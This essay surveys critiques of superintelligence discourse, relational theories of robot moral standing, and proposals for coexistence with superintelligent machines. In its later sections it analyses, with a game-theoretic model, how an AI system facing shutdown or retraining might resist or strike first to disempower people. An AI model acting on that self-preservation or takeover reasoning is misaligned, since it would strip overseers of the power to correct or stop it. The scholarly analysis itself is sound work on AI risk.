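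Some of the history is undisputed. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. But an idea's origins do not show that it is false. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed much of modern statistics while promoting eugenics, and the correlation coefficient is still a sound method. Gebru and Torres can reply that they are explaining motives and harms, which is a fair aim. If developers have a narrow idea of whose minds are valuable, that is a good reason to examine what they build, but it is not evidence about whether a superintelligence is possible or whether people could control it.

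Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts that the TESCREAL groups share assumptions that outsiders may miss. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cause deaths, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will greatly affect the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most things but both accept elections. People can also hold one of the seven TESCREAL beliefs without the others. For example, an effective altruist may fear AI without wanting to become posthuman.

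Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, because someone who believes AI could kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy. That goes too far, because philosophy matters too. In Bostrom's and Binder's calculations, counting future generations changed the best wait from months to decades. But Brennan is right that applying the label doesn't settle how dangerous AI is. According to Brennan, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, so a person can reject the whole bundle and still want much the same policy as Yudkowsky.

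Alexander Thomas, of the University of East London, emphasizes the economy more than ancestry. In *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (2024), he argues that nobody can judge enhancement technologies apart from the advanced capitalism in which companies develop them. A brain implant might benefit its user in principle, but the company that sells it also wants data and dependable customers. In a later paper, *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, he discusses a new "up wing" in politics whose supporters promise to overcome all natural limits, and he connects this outlook to authoritarian ideologies that are gaining power. His argument seriously challenges Kurzweil's merger, which would leave part of each person's mind on somebody else's servers. It is weaker against Hughes, who wants democratic control of enhancement for similar reasons.

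### How a future comes to seem inevitable

Some critics argue that believing superintelligence is coming helps drive the race to build it. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, calls this "the manufacture of inevitability". He points out that researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century. That timeline is short enough to attract investment but long enough to delay accountability. Investors fund AGI because it seems near, researchers follow the money, and governments hesitate to regulate companies that might win the race.

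AGI is a vague goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that treating it as the field's guiding aim has produced controversy rather than agreement on what researchers should pursue. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profits, a definition that a system could meet by selling advertising.

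Fisher and Severini trace the claim of inevitability to Vinge, who by 1993 was arguing that the advantages of superintelligence were so great that people would stop at nothing to build it first. They think that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believe this and so have a reason to hurry. They say they mainly want to show people how uncertain the prediction is, rather than to discredit those who believe it, so that governments realize they still have a choice.

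This is plausible, and arms races have worked in a similar way, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that superintelligence is a myth. Belief can bring money and talent to a project but can't make an impossible machine work, so a critic who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy should expect the race to end in wasted money. A critic who fears that the race will succeed has accepted much of what supporters of a ban believe. O'Sullivan's suspicion of executives who warn about their own products also doesn't apply to everyone who warns. Hinton, for example, left his job at Google in 2023, the year he began speaking publicly about the danger.

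### Pueyo's economy without people

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, took the prospect of superintelligence more seriously than most critics of the tech industry. In a thought experiment, he assumed that engineers had solved the technical problem of alignment, and asked what would happen if the machines faithfully served firms in a neoliberal economy. He defined this as an economy in which governments mainly create and support markets and avoid interfering with them.

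Pueyo thinks firms in such an economy tend to maximize growth whatever their managers want, because those that grow fastest come to dominate. Their growth depends on retained earnings (*RE*), the money they keep after paying everyone else. For all firms together, he writes:

*RE* = *F* − *w*·*L* − (*i* + *δ*)·*K* − *g*

*F* is output, which depends on natural resources, labour, capital and the state of the environment. *L* is labour and *w* is wages. *K* is capital, including intelligent machines, and *δ* is its depreciation. *i* is the dividends and interest that households receive on capital, and *g* is net taxes.

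Competition can act on these terms without anyone intending the result. Suppose two firms each start with capital of 100 and earn 15% a year after wages, depreciation and taxes. One pays its owners 10 percentage points of that return and reinvests 5, while the other reinvests all 15. After 20 years the first has capital of about 265 and the second has about 1,637, which is 86% of their combined capital.

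Output rises because superintelligent firms get more from each unit of energy and material. Pueyo expects a rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads to more use of a resource. The firms would use the savings to expand, so total consumption could grow until it met a limit such as the waste heat from energy use. They would also damage the environment, and that damage matters to people and animals even where it doesn't reduce output.

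Pueyo thinks human labour might fall to zero but doesn't take this for granted. Human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while current machines need minerals that are becoming scarce. Firms might therefore keep people for simple work and use machines as senior managers. Wages would still fall to what workers need to survive and work, partly because firms would use advertising and emotionally persuasive machines to make people crave consumption and work. If human labour could not compete at all, wages would fall to zero.

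The owners' share falls for the same reason. A firm that pays nothing to households can reinvest more than one that pays them, so Pueyo expects firms with no effective owners, or firms owned by other firms, to win. Dividends that firms pay each other cancel out in the total. Owners do some useful work now by allocating capital, but automated systems already did half to two-thirds of American share trading when he was writing. Firms would also try to reduce depreciation by making equipment last, except where competition forced them to replace it quickly.

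Pueyo expects governments to negotiate taxes with firms, keep enough money for surveillance and coercion, and make more and more decisions automatically. With few human customers left, firms would mostly buy from one another in order to grow, and production would continue without serving any human purpose.

The argument is weakest where it claims that owners would lose everything. When a firm reinvests its profits, its shares normally become more valuable, and a shareholder who needs money can sell some or vote for a dividend. To lose everything, owners would have to give up those rights or become unable to enforce them. Pueyo suggests that firms could persuade people to value investment for its own sake, but this is a further assumption, because competition alone does not guarantee it.

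Pueyo also rules out, by assumption, the most obvious remedy: a government could tax every firm at the same rate and give the money to its citizens, without putting any domestic firm at a disadvantage. He answers that governments compete for business, and that people living off firms that surpass them would be like parasites, which in nature usually die in large numbers and survive by breeding fast. The comparison is unconvincing because children and pensioners live on other people's work and the law protects them, though that protection depends on people being able to enforce the law.

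Bostrom had argued that even a tiny share of an astronomical economy would make everyone rich. Pueyo makes a good point in reply, that firms can outbid people for the resources that grow food if growth is mostly in virtual services while land and energy remain limited. He compares this to famines in which crops that people needed to eat had gone to biofuels. Although his thought experiment does not show that owners would lose, it shows that machines could do exactly what the market rewards and still leave most people destitute. Alignment research alone would not remove that danger.

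### What the critics would do instead

Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of a system meant to do everything. Engineers can test a program that reads X-rays on scans with known diagnoses, but nobody can list everything people might ask of a general system. However, very many people already use general systems, so following this advice would now mean withdrawing or restricting popular products.

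O'Sullivan wants governments to deal with harms that already exist, such as software that sets the pace of warehouse work and the trauma of people who screen violent material to train AI. He also wants to change who owns and controls the technology. Workers would help decide how their employers use it, the public or cooperatives would own important computing resources, and citizens' assemblies could reject uses such as facial recognition. He adds that governments could make developers show that their systems are safe before deployment and agree internationally to limit the most dangerous research, which is close to what supporters of a conditional ban ask for.

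Pueyo proposes degrowth, a planned move to an economy that uses less energy and material and shares more. He wants customers and public bodies to favour firms that pay well and use few resources, guided by a "common good balance sheet" that scores each firm's social and environmental record. He hopes the rich will support this because superintelligence threatens them too. However, each owner profits from expanding while others hold back. Torres makes a more sweeping proposal, to halt innovation and growth. Brennan objects that for most of history only half of children lived to 15, compared with 96% today. That objection applies less to Pueyo, who doesn't propose to give up medicine. But Pueyo says little about how a country that chose degrowth would deal with a rival that kept building.

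O'Sullivan also claims that every moment people spend on AGI alignment is a moment they don't spend on present harms. Experts' time is limited, so the two compete to some extent, but the competition need not be severe. In survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people worry more about catastrophe but not less about immediate harms. O'Sullivan himself notes that the European Union's AI Act covers both present harms and the risks of more powerful future systems. Independent audits and a duty to report serious incidents would help with both.

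The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most developed alternative to the idea of a singularity in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that after an AI method is invented, turning it into products and getting people to use them is slow, because organizations have to change how they work, and hospitals or airlines cannot safely learn by trial and error. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing part of many jobs. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than restrict powerful AI to a few companies, because they think such restrictions would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

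Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is strong for hospitals but weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works. A system that escaped control would not have to wait for customers either. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with members of the *AI 2027* team. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built strong AGI, but that strong AGI would not be normal if it were built and deployed in the near future. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

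## Relational accounts of living with machines

If people are to live with very capable machines, they will need some idea of how to treat them. The usual approach is to ask first what a machine is. A machine that can feel or reason may have moral standing, which means that people can wrong it and not just damage it, while any other machine is equipment. Some philosophers think this approach starts with the wrong question. On their relational account, a being's moral standing depends on the relations people have with it, so knowing what a machine is doesn't settle how people should treat it.

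### From properties to relations

The best-known defenders of this account are Mark Coeckelbergh of the University of Vienna and David Gunkel of Northern Illinois University. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, describe the view they oppose as a three-step argument:

1. A certain property is enough for a certain moral status.
2. This entity has that property.
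3. Therefore this entity has that status.

Relational theorists doubt that anyone can establish which property gives a being moral standing. Philosophers have proposed rationality, consciousness and sentience (the capacity to feel), but they have no agreed way to choose among them. The choice has also tended to favour the people making it. Jecker and Atuire (2022) point out in *The Moral Standing of Social Robots* that people once used tests of intellect and autonomy to deny full personhood to women, non-white people and people with cognitive impairments.

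The second step is no easier, because nobody can observe another being's feelings directly. We infer them from behaviour, and engineers can now produce much of that behaviour in machines.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh argue that, in practice, people decide who counts in the course of living with others, and afterwards "find" the property that seems to justify the decision. Parents, for example, don't check that a baby is conscious before they treat it as someone. Industrial farming likewise defines animals as raw material. A pig probably feels as much as a dog does, but most people know dogs as pets and pigs as food. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh conclude that standing comes from relations, and that the properties we cite are results of those relations.

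Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reach this conclusion in different ways. According to Times Higher Education's *Robot Rights, by David J. Gunkel*, Gunkel's 2018 book examines four combinations of answers to whether robots can have rights and whether they should. He finds that none of them settles the matter and turns to the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics begins when another being confronts us and calls for a response, before we know what it is. Coeckelbergh puts more weight on language and culture. In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, Coeckelbergh (2013) asks what conditions must hold before people ascribe standing to anything. Calling a robot "just a machine" or "she" already gives it a status.

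Relational accounts plausibly describe how people behave. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an experiment by Ladak and colleagues with 1,163 participants, in which four features of an AI system led people to give it moral consideration: a physical body, helpful social behaviour, independent decisions and emotional expression. Nobody had to verify that the system was conscious. The experiment shows how people grant moral standing, but they could be granting it to the wrong things.

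Accepted practices have been wrong before. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthesia, partly because many doctors believed newborns could not feel pain as adults do. The babies' parents loved them, so the practice did not result from a lack of relationships. It changed because parents protested and researchers produced evidence about what the babies were experiencing.

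Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that we have access to a thing only as it appears to us, never as it is in itself. Properties still matter on their account, but as they appear within a relation. They give the same answer to Henrik Sætra, who objected that relationalism is the properties approach in disguise, since how we relate to something depends on its properties. But the surgeons also had only appearances to go on, and some appearances were better evidence than others. A person who is unsure whether a being can suffer can look for more evidence, or be careful in the meantime. Jeff Sebo takes the second course in *The Moral Circle* (2025), where he argues that a being likely enough to be sentient deserves moral consideration. His approach allows for uncertainty about the second step, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement about which property matters.

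### Two household robots

Jecker, Atuire and Martin Odei Ajei compare two robots from novels. Klara, in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021), is a solar-powered companion to a sick girl, Josie. Adam, in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me* (2019), is sentient, rational and good at moral reasoning, but on their reading he never becomes close to his owners.

Suppose Josie grows up and her family wants to get rid of Klara. On a property-based view, what they may do depends on whether Klara feels anything. If she does, scrapping her may be a serious wrong even if nobody in the house would miss her. Otherwise, the family may dispose of her as they would a washing machine, as long as Josie doesn't mind.

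On a relational view, the family in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* has obligations to Klara, their robot companion, because of what she has been to them. Over the years she kept a sick child company and did all she could for her, and the household came to rely on her. The family doesn't have to settle whether Klara is sentient before honouring those obligations.

Jecker and Atuire reach a stronger conclusion through ubuntu, a tradition of African thought often summed up in the saying "a person is a person through other persons". The philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti described personhood in this tradition as something people grow into as their community incorporates them. Jecker and Atuire hold that a being qualifies as a person if it performs its social roles honourably, gives to its community and is loved there. Klara meets these conditions. The newer model in the shop, the B3, is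 technically better but worse at relationships, and customers never take to it. Adam doesn't count as a person on the ubuntu account, though he would for a Kantian or a utilitarian.

Klara holds a similar view. A scientist plans for Klara to replace Josie if the girl dies, because he has found nothing inside Josie that a machine couldn't continue. Klara decides that what was special about Josie was inside the people who loved her, not inside Josie, where he had looked.

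Jecker and Atuire's argument doesn't rest on relations alone. They also credit Klara with a "capacity to commune", which is a property of Klara herself. They need this property because a child's teddy bear can have a secure and much-loved place in a family without being a person. But including it means someone has to find out whether Klara really communes with people or only appears to.

### Companions, kin and critical posthumanism

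Other writers extend the idea of relation beyond a household and its robot. In *The Companion Species Manifesto* (2003), the theorist Donna Haraway argues that people and dogs have shaped each other over thousands of years, so neither can be fully understood alone. She disliked people treating dogs as furry children, because living well with an animal means learning what it needs. Klumbytė's *Algorithmic Kinning* applies Haraway's later work to intelligent machines. In that work, making kin means building affinities that don't depend on descent, with the aim of "living and dying well with each other". The comparison with dogs has limits, because a company can change the behavior of all its machines overnight with a software update.

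Rosi Braidotti is a leading figure in critical posthumanism, which questions the idea of "the human" that European humanism took for granted. In *The Posthuman* (2013), she argued that this supposedly universal human was modelled on a particular kind of European man, and that humanism ranked other people and species below him. She thinks of a person as embodied, located in a particular place and dependent on relations with other people, species and technology.

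In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Lewis, Arista and colleagues draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought, but stress that they don't speak for their communities. Noelani Arista uses the Hawaiian idea of *pono*, a state of balance and right conduct. She argues that AI now serves as a tool or slave that increases its developers' wealth and standing, which upsets the balance among people and between people and machines. Suzanne Kite writes that in Lakota thought stones are ancestors that can speak and help. AI is made partly of minerals, so forming a relation with it also means forming one with the mines they come from.

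Archer Pechawis explains that Plains Cree grammar divides things into animate and inanimate, and that the division can shift, as when certain toys become animate while a child plays with them. When he suggested to a dinner party of mostly Native friends that they might accept AI systems as kin, most were opposed, some vehemently. One later wrote to him that AI had already become an exploitative, capitalist technology. Keith Goulet, a Cree language keeper, was willing to accept an AI as a relative but not to treat it like a human one, just as he would not treat a baby giraffe as he treats his baby grandchild.

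Critical posthumanism and transhumanism both expect the boundary between people and machines to blur, but they disagree about what is worth keeping. Transhumanists keep the self-directed individual as their ideal, even in Kurzweil's merger of people with machines and Hughes's democratic transhumanism. Braidotti doubts that people were ever self-contained individuals. A transhumanist asks whether the user of a brain implant has consented and will benefit. The relational writers would also ask how the implant affects the other people and things it depends on. Lewis and colleagues compare "Singularitarians" to the colonizers of North America and the Pacific because they think both groups want to harness the power of others to benefit their own tribe.

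The transhumanist view of the individual has one advantage over relational accounts, in that it includes a right to refuse. If being a person depends on performing social roles well, a community can put heavy pressure on anyone who rejects an assigned role. Such pressure is troubling when applied to a robot built to be a child's companion, and more troubling when applied to a human.

### Noë's argument about slavery

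The philosopher Alva Noë argues that trying to make machines safe could wrong them. He is sceptical about the singularity, but in NHPR's *The Ethics Of The 'Singularity'* he considers what would follow if it came. He criticises Bostrom's proposal that people should give superintelligent machines human values. Noë argues that machines capable of having values would have needs and interests of their own and be persons like us, so imposing our values on them would be slavery. If machines can't have values, engineers are simply making safe appliances.

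The second half of the argument is hasty. A guide dog has wants, and its trainers shape them, but few people would call the dog a person or its training slavery. Enslaving someone also means overriding a will that already exists, and a model has no values to override before its makers train it. Nor can the makers leave it free to choose its first values, because any training will produce some values, and it would be odd to prefer accidental ones to ones chosen deliberately.

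Noë's objection is stronger against makers who retrain a machine with settled values because they dislike those values, and against makers who build a machine to want only to serve. A person raised from birth to want only servitude would have been wronged, even if they never complained. So the objection doesn't show that alignment is slavery, but if machines can be persons, it does limit what their makers may align them to.

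### Affection by design

A manufacturer could build all four features from the experiment by Ladak and colleagues into a robot. It could sell one that remembers birthdays, looks hurt when people ignore it and pleads with its owner not to cancel the subscription. If moral standing comes from relations, companies can manufacture it, and they would have good commercial reasons to do so.

The best reply is that the relation includes the company behind the robot. Jecker and Atuire say an ubuntu ethic requires people to design robots for the good of communities, not chiefly to predict and modify behaviour for profit. On this view, a robot that exploits a lonely person's affection is part of a bad relation, and the person's attachment doesn't settle what anyone owes the robot. In *The Ubuntu Robot*, Coeckelbergh (2022) asks what it would mean to build a robot around this tradition.

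This reply works, but it needs a way to tell a good relation from a bad one. A good relation obviously requires honesty, and a lonely owner most needs to know whether the robot cares about them or only acts as if it does. In *Social Robots and Society*, Nyholm distinguishes between having a morally relevant property, imitating it and representing it. Judging whether a companion robot is deceptive requires some such distinction, so we still have to ask what the robot is.

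### Those whom nobody loves

In McEwan's novel, Adam's owner smashes his head with a hammer. If Adam is sentient, this wrongs him, and his lack of close friends doesn't make it less wrong. Jecker and Atuire distinguish personhood from moral status, which comes in lesser degrees, so they could say that Adam has some moral status even if he isn't a person. Some readers will also dispute that he lacks ties, since he falls in love with his owner's girlfriend, but his protection from violence shouldn't depend on whether she loves him back.

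In a slave society, the prevailing relations deny moral standing to enslaved people. If moral standing is whatever those relations confer, the slaveholders made no moral mistake. Several critics, including the philosopher Vincent Müller, have made this charge of relativism against relational accounts.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that giving up fixed criteria doesn't make every standard acceptable. Communities have to establish standards together and keep renewing them, and a being's status, once established, is a social fact that no individual can change at will. They also cite Braidotti's view, which she calls "the antidote to relativism", that every claim to truth comes from a particular body and place. People can then ask who is making the claim and how much power they have. These replies show that a relational account can provide stable standards and a way to criticize power. But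 stability doesn't help the people a standard excludes, and to criticize the slaveholders' standard we need some reason to think it was wrong.

Gunkel's use of Levinas does better here. If another being's claim on us comes before any social ranking, the slaveholder failed to answer a claim that already existed. But standing then no longer depends on people's actual relations, and we still need to know which things can have such a claim, because encountering something isn't enough to distinguish a person from a parking meter.

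A mixed view seems more defensible. The capacity to suffer would give any being a claim against cruelty, whether or not anyone loved it, and relationships would add further duties. Goulet's proviso fits this view. A grandfather owes his grandchild more than he owes a baby giraffe, but that doesn't entitle him to hurt the giraffe. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would rightly object that this view still rests on the properties approach.

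### Birhane and van Dijk on human welfare

In *Robot Rights?* (2020), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and the design researcher Jelle van Dijk argue that the debate over robot rights is a mistake. In their view, being human means having a living body that experiences the world and depends on other people. They see machines as things that people live and act through, as a blind person uses a cane, so nobody can grant or deny a machine rights. They also reject the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's suggestion that robots should be our slaves, because nobody can dehumanize something that was never human. And they object when Gunkel and Coeckelbergh compare robots with women and enslaved people, because they think the comparison demeans those people.

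In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user, described a delivery robot blocking the ramp she needed to get from the road onto the pavement. Birhane and van Dijk say that worrying about the robot's rights in such a case would be "like protecting the gun instead of the victim". They would rather people addressed biased software, surveillance by household devices and the low pay of workers who label data for AI companies.

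In the later *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale add that the closest legal precedent for robot rights is the rights of corporations, which have helped capital at the expense of workers, consumers and voters. They fear that robot rights would shield companies from legal responsibility for what their machines do. This is their strongest point, because a robot's owner would probably invoke its rights. The objection counts more against that kind of legal right than against a moral duty not to be cruel to robots. The proposal to give AI systems legal rights in order to keep people safe needs separate treatment.

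A relational account can accept much of the rest. Ackerman had a relation with both the robot and the company that ran it, so anyone asking about relations would immediately have to consider her. Lewis and colleagues share Birhane and van Dijk's concern with oppression but draw a different lesson from it. Scientists and preachers once declared Indigenous people non-human, and Lewis and colleagues conclude that treating anything human-like as a slave corrupts every human relation it touches, including the master's.

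Birhane and van Dijk argue that a person who treats a lifelike robot as a slave becomes a slave owner in their own experience, though the robot suffers no injustice. They compare this to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving severe electric shocks to a man who was really an actor. The actor was unharmed, but some participants were traumatized by what they thought they had done. This kind of harm explains why people might owe it to themselves and one another to behave decently towards robots that feel nothing.

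Birhane and van Dijk's relational argument doesn't show that robots feel nothing. Their claim that machines lack lived, embodied experience is about a property of machines, so it needs evidence like any other such claim. In 2020 they also treated machines as social partners only in a distant vision, but very many people now talk to chatbots every week. Such wide use makes the question of how to treat machines harder to dismiss as armchair philosophy, and it also gives the companies that run them more of the influence that worried Birhane and van Dijk.

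### When the machines are stronger

Most of these writers have in mind machines that are weaker than people. A family can buy Klara and scrap her, and Adam's owner can destroy him. The moral question is whether people, as the stronger party, will be generous. A superintelligence would be stronger than people, and relational writers say little about what a stronger party owes a weaker one.

Their account looks less favourable to people if machines are the stronger party. If a superintelligence granted standing only to those it had relations with, a person who was no use to it and had never dealt with it would be in Adam's position. People could also find it hard to pass Jecker and Atuire's test of contributing to the community once machines did almost everything better. On a property-based view, people could at least point out that they suffer, which would be true whatever the machine felt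 about them.

Relational traditions also offer guidance for the powerful. For Levinas, responsibility to another doesn't depend on getting anything back. Desmond Tutu, whom Jecker and Atuire quote, said that a person with ubuntu is diminished when others suffer humiliation or oppression. The Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr. called on human communities to discipline themselves to act responsibly towards other forms of life and to seek agreements with them on terms that suit both sides. This would be good advice for a superintelligence, but humans couldn't make it comply if they were the weaker party.

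Pechawis is one of the few who discuss very powerful machines directly. He fears that they will work anonymously for governments and corporations and repeat their creators' mistakes with greater consequences and less accountability, but he doesn't expect them to go rogue. He proposes programming languages based on Indigenous thought, but admits that Indigenous developers could build only a tiny fraction of the world's AI. He also hopes that some self-aware machines will be curious enough to learn Indigenous languages and join in cultural life, though that would depend on the machines' own choice.

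Noë proposes that people try to persuade the machines that humans matter, and asks whether the weak can persuade the strong. He suggests that machines smarter than humans may also be more reasonable. However, pigs have benefited little from humans being much smarter than they are.

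## Proposals for coexistence with superintelligent machines

Anyone who proposes a plan for coexistence has to explain why machines more powerful than people would keep to it. They also have to describe what kind of life people would have, because an arrangement in which neither side replaces the other could make people the machines' partners or their captives.

### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, described twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). The table sorts them by who holds power and whether people survive, based on the one-sentence definitions in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017).

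| Scenario | Who holds power | Do people survive? | Is it coexistence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Libertarian utopia | People, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences, under a system of property rights | Yes | Yes |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI that enforces strict rules, which most people welcome | Yes | Yes |
| Protector god | A hidden AI that lets people feel in control | Yes | Yes |
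| Gatekeeper | Mostly people, but an AI stops anyone from building another superintelligence | Yes | Yes |
| Enslaved god | The people who confine a superintelligence | Yes | Yes, while they can confine it |
| Zookeeper | An AI that keeps people like zoo animals | Some do | Barely |
| Egalitarian utopia | People, cyborgs and uploaded minds, without private property | Yes | Doubtful |
| Descendants | AIs that give people a graceful exit | No | No |
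| Conquerors | AIs that get rid of people | No | No |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state that bans some AI research | Yes | No, as there is no superintelligence |
| Reversion | People who have given up modern technology | Yes | No, as there is no superintelligence |
| Self-destruction | Nobody | No | No |

The egalitarian utopia is a doubtful example of coexistence with superintelligent machines because Conn's definition of it doesn't mention superintelligence. A summary of the book on the website Innovation Vista places it among the futures in which nobody has an incentive to build a superintelligence. The utopia would still count as coexistence if the uploaded minds were much more capable than ordinary people.

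Six scenarios fit the definition of coexistence. People rule in the enslaved god scenario, neither side rules in the libertarian utopia, and a machine has final authority in the other four, although the gatekeeper uses its power for a single purpose. People in the zoo scenario survive but lament their fate, so survival alone is a poor test of success. Anyone who recommends coexistence should say which scenario they mean.

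### Mixed arrangements

The philosopher Adrià Harillo Pla thinks discussions of the singularity present too stark a choice between paradise and nightmare. In *Technological Singularity*, Harillo Pla (2026) arranges Tegmark's scenarios in six opposed pairs and looks for a middle position in each. He places private property with limits between the two utopias. He places an AI that advises people, as a spiritual guide might, between a god that secretly manages them and a god that they enslave.

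Harillo Pla then suggests that a superintelligence could combine all twelve scenarios. Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, so a very intelligent system would presumably choose whatever strategy suited each situation. It might maintain a libertarian utopia in one place and a dictatorship in another, or change how it treated the same people over time. Harillo Pla considers this more realistic than a pure utopia or a pure catastrophe, but acknowledges that the reasoning is speculative.

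History gives some support to the idea of a mixed outcome. The British ruled parts of India directly and left other parts to local princes, because it suited them. But a mixture that suits a superintelligence need not suit people, and his mixture includes keeping some of them in zoos. Extinction also can't be part of a mixture, since nobody would be left to enjoy the rest. How likely a mixed outcome is depends on what would sustain it, not on whether it lies between two extremes, and there are several proposals for what could sustain it.

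### Why both sides might strike first

The most detailed proposal relies on mutual advantage. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider AI systems that have goals partly in conflict with ours, can anticipate what people will do, and are moderately powerful. By "moderately powerful" they mean roughly human-level, with wide margins on both sides. Such a system has some chance of defeating or escaping human control but cannot count on it.

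Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. If a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the owner has a strong reason to switch off or retrain the first system. A system that can plan ahead will foresee this and have a reason to resist. If it harms someone while resisting, governments will probably side with the owner, so the system also has a reason to permanently disable people in general before they can respond.

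Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". Each can attack, which means trying to permanently disempower the other, or leave the other alone. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If neither does, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Only the order of these payoffs matters.

If the AIs leave people alone, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If the AIs attack, people get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. Attacking is better in both cases, and the AIs face the same choice. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

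Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect people to shut them down. A right not to be deleted might help, but it is fragile. In one version of the game, this right gives AIs 1,500 if they obey when people exploit them, more than the 1,000 they would get by rebelling, and people keep 3,500. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough to satisfy both sides, because the AIs would still need more than 1,000 to obey and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting them to leaving them alone.

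### How trade changes the game

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Their argument doesn't require AI systems to be conscious. Corporations aren't conscious and already have these rights, though Birhane and her colleagues saw that precedent as a warning against giving rights to AI systems.

People and AIs could make ordinary bargains small enough for a court to enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. Both sides would gain, because each would give up something it values less than what it receives. They could not rely on the courts to enforce a peace treaty, because if one side broke it and won, there might be no court left to hear the case.

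In the model, each completed trade gives both sides 3, while a successful attack gives the attacker 5,000. An attack ends the game, but trade can continue. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

| What the two sides do | Payoffs without rights | Payoffs with rights and long-run trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
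| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each |

Peace is now the best outcome for both sides, but it isn't guaranteed. A side that expects an attack still does better to attack, because it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Each side therefore needs some confidence that the other will hold back, though it needs less as the value of trade rises. If long-run trade is worth 5,001, the table implies that a side should hold back only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the other will too. The threshold falls to 50% if trade is worth 6,000, and to about 17% if it is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would itself build confidence, by showing that people understood the gains from trade and meant to pursue them.

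The two sides also have to be patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out the possibility that either side values later gains less, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades before peace became the better choice. But if later gains are discounted steeply enough, no number of trades is sufficient. Suppose each trade has a small chance, *q*, of being the last. The expected total is then 3/*q*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *q* is below 0.06%. At one trade a day, each side would have to expect the relationship to last more than about four and a half years. Larger or more frequent gains would shorten that time, but an AI that expected a newer model to replace it next month would have little reason to wait.

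There is some evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. These results concern people who needed one another, so they can't show that machines would continue to need us.

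### What machines would still need from people

Trade lasts only if people have something to sell. They could sell resources at first, but once those were sold, they would need to sell their work. Salib and Goldstein expect that AIs will eventually do every useful task better than people, but argue that this would not necessarily make human work worthless.

Their reason is comparative advantage, the economic principle that it can be worth hiring someone less skilled than yourself. Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in legal fees. In the same way, an AI whose main goal was to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, even if robots could do the job better, because controlling the robots would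 take computing power that it could use to find primes.

The argument depends on which resource the AI is short of. If it is short of specialized chips, people are cheap to employ, because they don't need those chips to live. If it is short of energy, it has a reason to take the world's power supply and let people starve. Pueyo's worry that firms would outbid people for land and energy applies when people also need the scarce resource. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI might escape an energy shortage by helping to develop fusion power, which is possible but too uncertain to rely on.

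The bargain holds only if the machines respond rationally to incentives, give enough weight to the future and lack something that people can provide without competing for it. They must also stand to lose something in a war. An AI that could win without losses would have much less reason to trade, and an AI with no use for human work would have no reason at all. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain such a system.

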